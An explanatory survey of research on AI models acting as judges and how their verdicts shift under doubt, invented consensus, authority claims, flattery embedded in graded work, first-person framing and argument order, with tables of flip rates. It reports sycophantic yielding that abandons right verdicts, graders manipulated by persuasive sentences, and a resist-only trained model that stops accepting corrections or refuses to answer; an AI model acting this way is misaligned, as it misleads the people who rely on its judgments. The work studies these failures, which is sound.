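A judge that withstands one form of pressure may give way to another. In *Jagged Judges*, the items that flipped under mild doubt overlapped only modestly with those that flipped under invented consensus (rank correlation 0.36). Huang and Zhang compared models on a set of moral questions and found almost no relation between how far a stated opposing opinion moved a model and how far a bare challenge moved it (average rank correlation −0.01). The opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38 points and the bare challenge raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points, respectively.

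Small differences in a script can therefore change which model looks gullible. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested three small open models and found that naming a preferred answer in the challenge made them 14 to 50 points more likely to adopt it. Flip rates for challenges that name an answer are not comparable with flip rates for challenges that only express doubt.

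### Two-way and five-point scales

A single challenge flipped two-way verdicts much more often than five-point ones. Mild doubt changed 14% of two-way verdicts and almost no five-point verdicts. The gap narrowed with repeated challenges and nearly disappeared after ten rounds of invented consensus. Two-way verdicts tended to flip immediately or not at all, while five-point scores shifted gradually over several turns.

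*Jagged Judges* counts a flip on the five-point scale only when the score moves by at least two places, or from the midpoint to either end. A change from 4 to 3 doesn't count, even though it would put a post back online if a platform removes posts that score 4 or more. The result therefore doesn't show that a five-point scale is safer.

On conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, 61% of the flips on the two-way scale went towards "unsafe", compared with 22% on the five-point scale. The researchers suggest that a five-point score can move towards leniency in small steps, whereas a two-way judge can only switch between safe and unsafe. The mix of first verdicts may also contribute. Every challenge opposed the judge's verdict, so a judge that had called most items safe could flip mostly towards "unsafe".

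Someone appealing the removal of a post challenges only an "unsafe" verdict. The overall flip rates combine challenges to "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, so a platform can't use them to work out how many of its removals would be upheld on appeal.

### Why most flips made verdicts worse

On the five of six datasets that have ground truth, 56–63% of the flips under scripted challenges were corrupting, as were 70% of the flips the persuader won. Corrective flips were a statistically significant majority in three of the 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge.

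*Jagged Judges* concludes that sycophancy consistently overpowers accurate reassessment. The loss of accuracy is real, but the share of flips that are corrupting, meaning from right to wrong, can't establish that sycophancy caused it. When only two verdicts are possible, every flip either corrupts a right verdict or corrects a wrong one. If a judge is right 60% of the time and flips right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, 60% of its flips will be corrupting. If it is right 75% of the time and 60% of its flips are corrupting, it must be flipping its wrong verdicts at twice the rate of its right ones. Such a judge has some ability to recognise its errors, but the challenges still make it less accurate overall.

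Dutta and Moharir had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each compare 100 pairs of chatbot answers, giving 200 verdicts. Two verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the request exactly, and none changed when they asked again in neutral terms. The researchers then argued for the rejected answer, expressed doubt about the verdict in its favour, or claimed that experts disagreed with the verdict. The judges changed 49% of their verdicts overall and 74% when told that experts disagreed. After those challenges, their agreement with human preferences fell from 67% to 48%.

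The opening section gave the rates: 68% of the verdicts were right at first (p), and the judges gave up 45% of those (d) and corrected 54% of the rest (c). The reported share of harmful flips follows from them:

harmful share = pd / [pd + (1 − p)c]

= (0.68 × 0.45) / (0.68 × 0.45 + 0.32 × 0.54)

= 0.306 / 0.479

= 64%

Flipping verdicts at random would have given 68%, so the judges did only slightly better than chance at choosing which verdicts to change. Accuracy fell about 13 points, from 68% to 55%.

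For challenges to raise accuracy, the share of errors the judges corrected had to be more than 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1, times the share of right verdicts they gave up. The actual ratio was 1.2, the same as the likelihood ratio of the student's bare protest in the history exam. To break even, the judges would have had to correct 96% of their errors while giving up the same share of right verdicts, or correct the same share of errors while giving up no more than about 25% of their right verdicts.

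The experiment challenged every verdict. If parties appealed only some verdicts, and hearings still corrected wrong verdicts and spoiled right ones at the same rates, appeals would raise accuracy as long as fewer than about 55% of the appealed verdicts were right.

### Choosing the target without looking at the verdict

When every challenge opposes the judge's verdict, a judge that changes its verdict always switches to the answer the challenge favoured. It may have followed the suggestion, or it may have become less confident in its verdict and switched to the only other answer. To separate these explanations, Dutta and Moharir ran a counterbalanced version in which they chose the answer each challenge would favour without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half the challenges supported that verdict.

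In this version the judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, and 31.7% when the challenger claimed authority. The changes did not favour the answer named in the challenge. After the challenge, 49.4% of verdicts matched that answer, compared with 51.3% when the judges were simply asked again in neutral terms. The researchers conclude that pressure made the verdicts easier to reverse but did not steer them towards a chosen answer.

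If neutral re-asking changed nothing, as in the first version, the figures imply that the two judges changed about 21% of their verdicts when the challenge supported their choice and about 18% when it opposed it. A judge that was only agreeing with the speaker would have kept its verdict when the challenge supported it. The two judges seem to have treated any follow-up message that took a side as a sign that something was wrong.

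The 18% is also hard to reconcile with the 49% from the first version. A challenge that opposes the verdict should have the same effect however the researchers chose it. The counterbalanced version had roughly 300 opposing challenges, too many for chance to explain the gap, so the two versions probably differed in some other way, such as the wording. Until someone identifies the difference, 49% is an unreliable estimate of how often an opposing message would succeed, even for these two judges.

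The challenges also did less damage in the counterbalanced version, where claimed authority lowered agreement with human preferences by about 3 points instead of 20. In the first version, challenges changed the positions of six of the eight entries in a ranking built from the judges' verdicts. In the counterbalanced version, the overall ranking of six named systems stayed the same, although each type of challenge on its own moved two or three of them.

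Dutta and Moharir also sent some judges a sequence of challenges. 10% of the verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, then 39% after a claim of authority, then 19% after an argument. The drop from 39% to 19% means that some judges had returned to their first verdict, so an operator who recorded only the last reply would miss much of the instability.

Both judges in this study are old models from the same company. Newer models may be much harder to sway. Huang and Zhang found that Claude Opus 5 did not yield when challenged on their moral questions, even those on which most other models gave way easily. But a single sentence of pressure is a mild test, and in *Jagged Judges* most of the persuader's effect came after the first turn.

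### Which verdicts change

The best predictor *Jagged Judges* found of which verdicts will flip is agreement among judges. The researchers counted how many of the nine judges shared the majority verdict before any challenge. The larger the majority, the less often the item flipped, with an average correlation of 0.59 in magnitude. A single judge's consistency was a weaker predictor, at 0.42 when the judge was asked the same thing ten times and 0.37 when two arguments swapped places. Larger majorities went with fewer flips in all 84 combinations of task and challenge, though in one the link was close to zero.

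The likely reason is that judges, like people, disagree on hard cases, and verdicts on hard cases are easier to change. In one safety dataset, citing an invented consensus changed 27% of the two-way verdicts on items where three human annotators had agreed and 37% where they had split. Dutta and Moharir saw the same pattern with only two judges, where 43% of verdicts flipped if the judges had agreed at first and 75% if they had disagreed.

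An operator could poll several models before hearing an appeal and send the cases where they disagree to a person. This would flag fragile verdicts but wouldn't necessarily catch wrong ones, because even nine judges can share a mistake, such as a preference for long essays. A student with a good case therefore still deserves a hearing when the panel is unanimous.

Researchers can measure a model's own uncertainty in a similar way, by asking it the same question many times and seeing how often its answers differ. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven models, asking each question 50 or 100 times before suggesting a new answer. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched to the suggested answer 22% of the time when its earlier answers had varied and 5.5% when they had all agreed. On medical diagnosis, the rates were 18% and 17%. Uncertainty therefore explains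 part of the yielding, but a model sometimes yields even when it has given the same answer every time.

Huang and Zhang found that a mild opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on moral questions where a model's own answers varied than on those where they never did. But most questions were in the second group, and for the three models that opinions moved most, that group still accounted for about half of the total effect. For those models, a filter that sent a person only the cases where the model's answers varied would miss that half.

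Asking the judge how confident it is doesn't help much. Dutta and Moharir's judges always reported confidence between 70 and 100 out of 100, even on verdicts they later reversed. In 95% of the reversals under claimed authority, they reported less confidence in the new verdict than in the original. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) is more encouraging. It reports that a model was highly sensitive to opposing advice up to a certain level of initial confidence and tended to keep its choice above that level. But an operator can't use such a threshold if the judge reports high confidence in everything.

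None of these results shows that AI judges yield more easily than people would. *Jagged Judges* did not test human judges with the same challenges. Laban and colleagues note that students usually gain marks when they change a test answer after reflection, but nobody is pressing those students to change it.

### New reasons for a new verdict

When Dutta and Moharir's judges reversed themselves, they mostly wrote new justifications instead of amending the old ones. The average overlap between the two explanations was 23%, and in 37% of cases it was below 20%. The researchers read this as rationalisation after the fact, and it may well be, but a judge that had found a real mistake would also need different words to defend the opposite answer. A better test is whether the new explanation identifies an error in the old one. For example, a judge that restores the student's mark for the proof should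 be able to say that it misread line 3.

Huang and Zhang could look for this kind of checking because one of their tasks was arithmetic. The models followed two counters through a series of steps and determined whether one had passed a threshold. Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new calculations in 15% of its second replies. Under most of the civil challenges, this rose to 70–91%, and at least 85% of the replies with calculations ended on the right answer. When the challenge stated an opposing opinion, the model changed its wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than its right ones.

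Claude Haiku 4.5 also changed many answers when given the same opinion, but it showed no calculation for most of those changes. It changed right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 16 points.

Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the easier judges to sway in *Jagged Judges*, where it kept only 51% of its verdicts. Most of the tasks there were matters of interpretation, such as whether a text reads as if an AI wrote it, which a judge can't check by calculation. Even in arithmetic, written working didn't ensure that the model would correct a mistake. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a full derivation with one corrupted step, it defended the wrong answer against bare challenges better than when it had only the answer.

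## Experiments that vary the wording, the speaker and the order of arguments

Researchers test whether an AI judge weighs arguments fairly by keeping an argument's substance fixed, or nearly fixed, and changing how it reaches the judge. For example, a student who thinks the judge misread line 3 of a proof could reply to the judge or ask a second judge to compare the objection with the original comment, or could have added a note to the proof beforehand. The point about line 3 is equally good each way, so a fair judge would give it the same weight.

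### Replies and side-by-side comparisons

*Challenging the Evaluator* tested eight models on 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice sets, on subjects such as medicine and logic. Each model answered with written reasoning. The researchers, Sungwon Kim and Daniel Khashabi, then selected questions on which another model had reasoned to a different answer. The first model was right on about half of these, and the other model was right on the rest.

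Each model received the rival answer and its reasoning once as a user's reply and once alongside the model's own answer. In the second case, a single message presented both answers and asked which was more accurate.

Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often when it came as a reply, although for DeepSeek V3 the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini adopted it less often. The table shows the share of right answers that each model gave up in these two settings and after four other kinds of reply. The last row gives the average share of wrong answers that the models corrected.

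| Model | Side by side | Reply with full reasoning | Reply with half the reasoning | Formal reply, answer only | "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | "The answer should be C." |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 22.3% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 3.0% | 27.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 23.5% | 9.6% | 10.1% | 10.2% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16.3% | 20.8% | 13.5% | 6.9% | 19.2% | 59.7% |
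| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.1% | 66.5% | 57.6% | 16.5% | 40.6% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.7% | 26.8% | 13.9% | 2.8% | 15.7% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 80.3% | 62.3% | 34.5% | 88.9% | 97.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.7% | 49.6% | 44.2% | 33.6% | 54.6% | 86.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.5% | 66.7% | 50.8% | 24.1% | 84.0% | 96.6% |
| Average, right answers given up | 31.1% | 45.2% | 34.3% | 16.4% | 42.5% | 75.7% |
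| Average, wrong answers corrected | 55.7% | 66.4% | 51.9% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 92.9% |

Side-by-side comparison preserved more right answers than replies with full reasoning did, but led to fewer corrections. When half the answers were right initially, comparison raised accuracy by about 12 points and replies by 11. The gap widens when the judge is better. If a judge was right 80% of the time, every party appealed, and these average rates still held, accuracy would fall to about 66% with comparison and 57% with replies. Comparison would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 64% of the appealed verdicts were right, and replies only if fewer than about 60% were. These figures are rough because the sample contained only questions on which the models disagreed, which are probably harder than most.

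Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to start a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation task. An operator could do the same with appeals by giving a fresh copy of the judge the proof, the original comment on line 3 and the student's objection. It isn't clear which part of the change helps, because it removes the user, ends the conversation in which the model had committed to an answer, and limits the choice to two answers.

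### Reasons and bare assertions

Adding reasoning made a formal reply more persuasive whether or not the reasoning was sound. Compared with giving only the answer, full reasoning raised acceptance by 35 points for right answers and 29 points for wrong ones. The models changed their answers more often, but a change was weaker evidence that the original answer was wrong. The ratio of corrected errors to abandoned right answers, which has to be high for a hearing to raise accuracy, fell from 1.9 to 1.5.

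The quality of the reasoning did make some difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored both arguments in 319 of the disagreements on a 25-point scale. When the tested model had changed its answer, the rival argument scored 0.9 points higher on average, and when it had kept its answer, its own argument scored 2.6 points higher. Since another AI judge gave these scores, they may reflect the biases of such models as much as the soundness of the arguments.

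One kind of reply, similar to the student's objection to line 3, briefly stated the first point where the two arguments diverged, without naming the rival answer. After these replies, the models abandoned 38% of their right answers and corrected 59% of their wrong ones, so they were about 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. Pointing to a specific step therefore separated good objections from bad ones no better than full reasoning did.

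The largest effect came from a reply that gave no reasons, "The answer should be C," after which the models gave up 76% of their right answers. After a formal message proposing the same answer, they gave up 16%. Kim and Khashabi attribute this gap to casual assertiveness. But the formal message also included an instruction to consider the model's own earlier analysis, and a model could easily treat "The answer should be C" as an instruction to answer C. Some of the gap may be due more to these instructions than to tone.

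Confidence seems to matter, however. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which sycophancy rose as the user's wording went from a question to a statement to a firm conviction. The two casual replies fit that pattern, since the one that began with a question was much less persuasive.

### Persuasive sentences inside the work

The judged party can also try to influence the judge before it gives a verdict. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models score wrong solutions to mathematics problems on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o wrote the solutions with deliberate errors, and people checked that the reasoning was coherent and easy to follow. The researchers then added seven kinds of persuasive language without changing the mathematics.

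The table covers four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5) on six sets of problems, which makes 24 combinations. The last column averages only the combinations where the score rose.

| Appeal to | What the added sentence told the judge | Combinations in which the score rose | Average rise in those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The writer took care and hopes for fairness in return | 23 of 24 | 2.3% |
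| Consistency | The judge has marked similar solutions highly | 22 of 24 | 3.6% |
| Identity | A model built for logic will naturally agree | 20 of 24 | 2.3% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert checked the solution | 18 of 24 | 2.5% |
| Flattery | A judge this expert will see the reasoning | 16 of 24 | 1.2% |
| Majority | About 93% of people agree | 11 of 24 | 1.4% |
| Pity | The writer did their best in hard circumstances | 7 of 24 | 0.9% |

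These effects are small. A rise of 3.6% on a typical score of 3.6 is about 0.13 points out of 5. Even without a persuasive sentence, the four judges gave the wrong solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4. Some of those points may be deserved, because the instructions also rewarded clarity and completeness, but the judges probably inflated the scores more by overlooking the error than because of the flattery.

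Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge they tested is vulnerable, but the evidence for GPT-4o is mixed. The marks it gave fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of appeal and problem set, and by about 0.7% on average across all 42. Claiming that 93% of people agreed lowered its marks on all six sets, by 3% to 7%. A student who knew the judge was GPT-4o could still gain by appealing to reciprocity, which raised its marks on five of the six sets.

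Majority claims worked poorly here, but invented consensus succeeded in *Jagged Judges*, where three written arguments came with the claim. The judge here read one sentence with an unexplained percentage.

Larger models were not reliably harder to influence. In the Qwen 2.5 family, appeals to consistency raised scores by an average of 3.7%, 8.5%, 7.9%, 2.4% and 4.0%, from the smallest model to the largest. Hwang and colleagues counted more successful attempts against Llama 3.1 70B than against the 8B version.

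Combining two appeals had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, an appeal to consistency alone raised scores by 2.4% on average and an appeal to identity alone by 1.5%, but the two together raised them by 7.8%. A real student could combine all seven appeals.

Side-by-side judging didn't remove the problem, because the persuasive sentence was part of one of the solutions. When the same Qwen judge compared pairs of solutions to 100 problems, the first set won 36% and tied 23%. With an appeal to consistency added, the first set won 42% and tied 17.5%, so the added language mostly turned ties into wins. An operator who relies on comparison would also need to remove such sentences from the solutions. A claim about an expert is easier to remove than a subtle overstatement in the reasoning.

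### Warning the judge

Hwang and colleagues told the Qwen judge to "ignore any attempts to persuade you for a higher score" and to mark only the quality of the solution. The warning reduced the effect of consistency and pity but did not help against identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason step by step before marking tended to make persuasion more effective, because the judge often included the persuasive claims in its justification.

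This was a weak test of warnings because it used only one judge and one set of problems. No single appeal had raised the average score on those problems by more than 1.8%, so there was little for a warning to prevent. The experiment also included no correct solutions. A warning might make a judge suspicious of everything the student writes, leading it to mark down sound work or dismiss a valid appeal. An operator would need to measure how often each happens before relying on a warning.

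### Who seems to be speaking

A judge may treat a claim differently when it is attributed to a person. In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) gave five models answers to 790 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether humans really landed on the moon in 1969. They presented each answer as a statement and asked if it was correct. They also presented it as a reply from "Speaker 2" in a two-line conversation and asked if that speaker was correct.

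Adding a speaker made three of the five models more likely to accept claims. GPT-4o mini's acceptance rate rose from 60% of the true statements to 75% of the correct speakers, but its rejection rate fell from 80% of the false statements to 67% of the incorrect speakers. Its overall accuracy barely changed, from 70% to 71%. Mistral Small 3 and Gemma 3 12B shifted in the same direction, while Llama 3.1 8B became slightly more likely to reject claims.

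The two questions may not be quite equivalent. The statements took the form "The correct answer to [question] is [answer]", so a model could reject a true answer because it seemed incomplete or was one of several acceptable answers. That might explain why Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 31% of true statements.

Rabbani and colleagues then told each model that its answer was incorrect and asked it to re-evaluate. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 6% on true statements and from 75% to 25% on correct speakers. Mistral Small 3's accuracy on false statements fell less, from 90% to 66%. Neither framing consistently protected the models. The researchers challenged only correct answers, so accuracy could only fall, and we can't tell from these results how many mistakes the same challenge would have corrected.

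People appealing a moderation decision usually write in the first person, which can also affect the verdict. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton used Wikipedia discussions that ended in a personal attack. They replaced one participant's username with "Me", left the messages unchanged, and asked four models which participant's behaviour was more problematic.

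With the original usernames, the models named the attacker 67% of the time on average. This fell to 59% when the researchers changed the attacker's username to "Me". When they removed the attack itself and left only the earlier messages, the same change lowered the rate from 48% to 38%.

The effect varied widely between models. Changing the attacker's name to "Me" lowered the rate from 62% to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 63% to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 78% to 76% for GPT-4.1 mini. The new name made almost no difference to whether the models recognised that an attack had occurred, but when they did recognise one, they blamed the attacker 10 percentage points less often.

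Calling an innocent participant "Me" appeared to improve the judgments, mostly because the model avoided blaming "Me". In a conversation between two people, that left only the attacker to blame. The improvement in identifying the attacker was 13 points with two speakers and had disappeared with six.

An operator could give the participants neutral names before the judge reads a dispute. This is simple for a transcript but harder for an appeal written as a personal account, which would have to be rewritten without losing any facts.

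Telling the story in the first person doesn't always help the narrator. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) reports that a model sided with the narrator in 13 of 36 first-person accounts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, a difference that could be due to chance. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which sounding confident hurt the narrator, who had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was at fault with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

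Making the judge an outsider may also have a drawback. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models predicted whether an argument would change someone's mind. When they played the person hearing the argument, the models made different kinds of error. As outside observers, they all erred mostly by predicting that the person would not be persuaded when in fact they were. Predicting someone else's reaction is a different task from assessing an argument, but the result is a reason to check that a detached judge still recognises good appeals.

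### When one side has the better advocate

Students and users differ in how well they argue, and so do the AI models they might ask for help. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, examined how much this matters in law. They took 15 appeal-court cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, assuming that competent experts could reasonably disagree about them. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty judge set-ups decided the cases after reading the facts and one argument from each side.

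The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if advocacy made no difference. On average across pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, it won between 63% and 91% of the time. For the large closed models (the versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT that were current when the study began), that range was 66% to 79%.

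The lower averages are less striking than they look because the measure counts a lead for either advocate. With about 100 trials per pairing, a judge choosing at random would score around 54%.

A better advocate should sometimes win, because finding a precedent that the other side missed gives the judge a reason to decide differently. It is more troubling if an advocate wins only by putting the same points more fluently. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate these two explanations by giving advocates a summary of the arguments the lawyers had made in the real case. If advocates won by having better points, the summary should have helped the weaker ones catch up.

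The summary helped a little, shrinking the advantage of stronger advocates in 14 of the 20 judge set-ups, but never by a statistically significant amount. In a more direct test, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued against a copy of itself, with only one copy given the summary. The GPT-4o copy with the summary won 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the judge, and the GPT-5.1 copy with it won 51% to 59%. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, which is unlikely to be chance, though only one result was statistically significant by itself.

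The comparison between countries weakly supports the same conclusion. Suttle and Lillis assumed that the models know more American law than Irish law. If so, a judge that can evaluate the legal content should respond more to argument quality in American cases, and the models did in 34 of 40 comparisons. But there were only five cases from each country, so the particular cases chosen may account for some of the difference.

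Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs. Both favoured GPT-5.1 overall, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The AI judges seem to have marked GPT-4o's arguments down for something that didn't put off these two readers.

The number of arguments had no consistent effect across judges. All four Qwen judges favoured the advocate who made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. A party that knew which model was judging could adjust the number of points in its appeal to suit that model, without adding anything of substance.

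### Reversing the order

Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. The winner changed in 11% of trials judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14–17% of those judged by GPT-5.1, 16–18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning.

Part of this is ordinary variation between runs. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided the cases several times without hearing any arguments, it gave its less common answer 8–11% of the time. At that rate, two identical runs could disagree in as many as 15–20% of trials, so the model's 11% disagreement between the two orders may have nothing to do with order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was steadier without arguments. The same calculation gives at most 6–10% disagreement between identical runs, so order probably did matter for that model.

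Only eight of the 20 set-ups consistently favoured one position, three the first and five the second. Randomising the order would keep such a bias from benefiting either side overall, but individual verdicts would still depend on the order drawn. An operator could instead run each comparison in both orders and send the case to a person if the results differ.

### Hearing one advocate or two

Suttle and Lillis also tested what happens when the judge receives an argument from only one side. Each judge first decided the case from the facts alone, then received GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result. In one version, the argument came in a new session with no record of the judge's earlier decision, and in the other it came as a reply in the same conversation. The table shows how often selected judges changed their decision.

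| Judge | Argument in a new session | Argument as a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, longer reasoning | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% |
| Magistral Small | 86% | 92% |

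The Claude models gave way far more often in conversation, as most models did in *Challenging the Evaluator*. GPT-5.1 and the larger open models did the opposite, and seem to have been steadier when they could see their earlier decisions. So whether a new session makes appeals safer depends on the model.

The outcome also depends on what the new session contains. DeepSeek changed 76% of its decisions when a fresh session showed it only the student's objection. In a side-by-side comparison, the judge would also see the reasoning behind the original mark.

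A poor judge can seem hard to influence when it hears two advocates. In the two-sided trials, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning seemed the least influenced of all the judges, because the stronger advocate won only about 58% of the time. But it changed 82% of its decisions after hearing one side in a new session, and more than half when the parties swapped places. It probably failed to tell strong arguments from weak ones, which made the outcome close to random. The larger closed models were hard to sway in the one-sided trials too, at least in a new session, which suggests that they relied more on their own analysis. In formal debate, the advocates can also answer each other, which may make weak arguments easier to spot.

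### Arguments that add something new

A judge that never changed a verdict would get a perfect score on most tests of presentation. It would ignore flattery, invented experts and the word "Me", but also the student's valid objection about line 3. Hwang and colleagues used only wrong solutions, and Rabbani and colleagues challenged only right answers, so neither study could detect this flaw.

*Challenging the Evaluator* comes closer because the rival answer was right about half the time. When the models judged the two answers side by side, they accepted 56% of the right rival answers and 31% of the wrong ones, so their judgments depended partly on whether the rival answer was right. But the models that wrote the wrong answers were trying to answer correctly. A student who only wants a higher mark could try many wrong arguments and send the most convincing one, and the judge might accept far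 more than 31% of arguments chosen this way.

The legal advocates did have an interest in winning, and some of them may have raised points the judge would otherwise have missed. But Suttle and Lillis chose cases with no agreed right answer, so they could measure how often an argument changed a decision, not whether the new decision was better.

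## Experiments that test whether judges accept right challenges and reject wrong ones

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether an appeal improved the verdict. They send the judge good objections to its wrong verdicts and bad objections to its right ones, and score it on both. In the example of the four-line proof, the judge should accept the student's objection if the judge misread line 3, and reject it if the line does say "k is even".

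These experiments are the most direct test because they measure both the share of wrong verdicts the judge corrects (c) and the share of right verdicts it gives up (d), the two rates that determine whether hearings raise accuracy. Both rates are 100% for a judge that accepts every challenge and zero for one that rejects every challenge. In most of these experiments, though, the models defended their own answers to exam questions instead of marking someone else's work, so the rates are only a rough guide to how AI judges behave.

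### Right and wrong changes in SycEval

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions, then disputed every answer. Each rebuttal argued for the right answer if the model had been wrong, and for a wrong answer otherwise. The simplest rebuttals only told the model that it was mistaken. Stronger versions added a claim to authority, then a justification, then a citation with an abstract. A small model, Llama 3 8B, wrote the supporting material.

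| Model | Changed to the right answer | Changed to a wrong answer | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.2% | 9.3% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 39.1% | 18.3% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 14.4% | 56.7% |
| All three | 43.5% | 14.7% | 58.2% |

These figures are shares of all usable responses, so they are not the rates c and d. A model that starts with more wrong answers has more to correct, so Gemini may lead only because it did worse at first. The comparison between subjects has the same problem. About 90% of the changes in algebra were towards the right answer, compared with 52% in medicine. This may be because a model can rework an algebra problem once someone disputes the answer, or because more of the first answers in algebra were wrong.

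Simple rebuttals produced the most corrective flips, while rebuttals with citations produced the fewest corrective flips and the most corrupting ones. For Gemini, however, the type of rebuttal made no significant difference. The models could not look up the citations, so the citations worked much like the unchecked one in the history exam.

Fanous and colleagues call every change of answer sycophancy, "progressive" if it led to the right answer and "regressive" if it led to a wrong one. Three quarters of the sycophancy they report is therefore correction. *FIGS* (2026) found a similar problem with another test, SYCON. In 55 conversations, the user presented valid new evidence and the model should have revised its position. SYCON's method recorded a flip in 25 of them, which would count against the model.

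### Why training in one direction fails

In October 2024, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to train models to do both things well. Their method, persuasion-balanced training, takes its examples from arguments between two small models:

1. Two models answer the same trivia question separately, which makes disagreement more likely.
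2. They argue for up to four turns. At each turn, a model writes several alternative replies. Some try to persuade through logic, emotion or credibility, while others follow an instruction to be accepting or resistant. The conversation branches like a tree.
3. Each reply earns a point if its answer is right, plus all the points earned by the replies that follow from it. A plain "I disagree" can therefore score well if it leads to right answers later.
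4. The researchers pair alternative replies that give different answers, and mark the higher-scoring one as preferred. Some pairs reward holding firm and others reward giving way. Pairs of the first kind are more common, so the researchers discard some to balance the two.
5. The model being trained first learns to imitate the preferred replies. It then goes through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones.

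For comparison, the researchers trained some copies only on pairs that rewarded resistance and others only on pairs that rewarded acceptance. Half the test examples attacked a right answer, and half corrected a wrong one. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they trained.

| Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
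| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist challenges almost eliminated its ability to accept corrections and, on average, didn't help it keep its right answers. Results varied widely between runs, and in some the model refused to answer questions at all. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, resistance training raised the share of right answers kept from 27% to 55%, but the share of wrong answers corrected fell from 59% to 19%.

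A test made up only of wrong challenges would not have shown this damage. On a set of conversations that push misinformation, the untrained 70B model adopted the false claim 61% of the time, the balanced model 23% and the resist-only model 15%. The resist-only model scored best on that test even though it could hardly accept a correction.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the balanced 8B model decided when to switch answers. They could predict 96% of its decisions, almost entirely from the probabilities the model assigned to its old answer and the proposed one. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference, and neither did whether the new answer was right once they had accounted for those probabilities. The model seems to have learned to pick whichever answer it already rated more probable. That works well for trivia it has partly learned, but it wouldn't help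 a student whose valid objection the judge rates as improbable.

### Later attempts at balance

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested nine models on professional knowledge and on safety, with three rounds of persuasion towards a specific answer. On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o corrected 85% of its wrong answers and gave up 51% of its right ones. On the safety questions, it corrected 26% and gave up 12%. GPT-4o therefore kept 49% of its right answers on the knowledge questions. The paper gives 27% because it counts the kept answers as a share of all the questions, including those GPT-4o first got wrong.

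Evidence did little to help the models tell right answers from wrong ones. When a challenge added evidence to the repeated answer, the rate at which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini corrected wrong answers rose by 7.7 percentage points, and the rate at which they abandoned right ones rose by 8.7. A language model had written the evidence for both sides, so the wrong answers had plausible support too.

Tan and colleagues then tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B. They gave one copy a prompt telling it to be cautious and critical, trained another only to resist challenges, and trained a third both to resist and to accept them.

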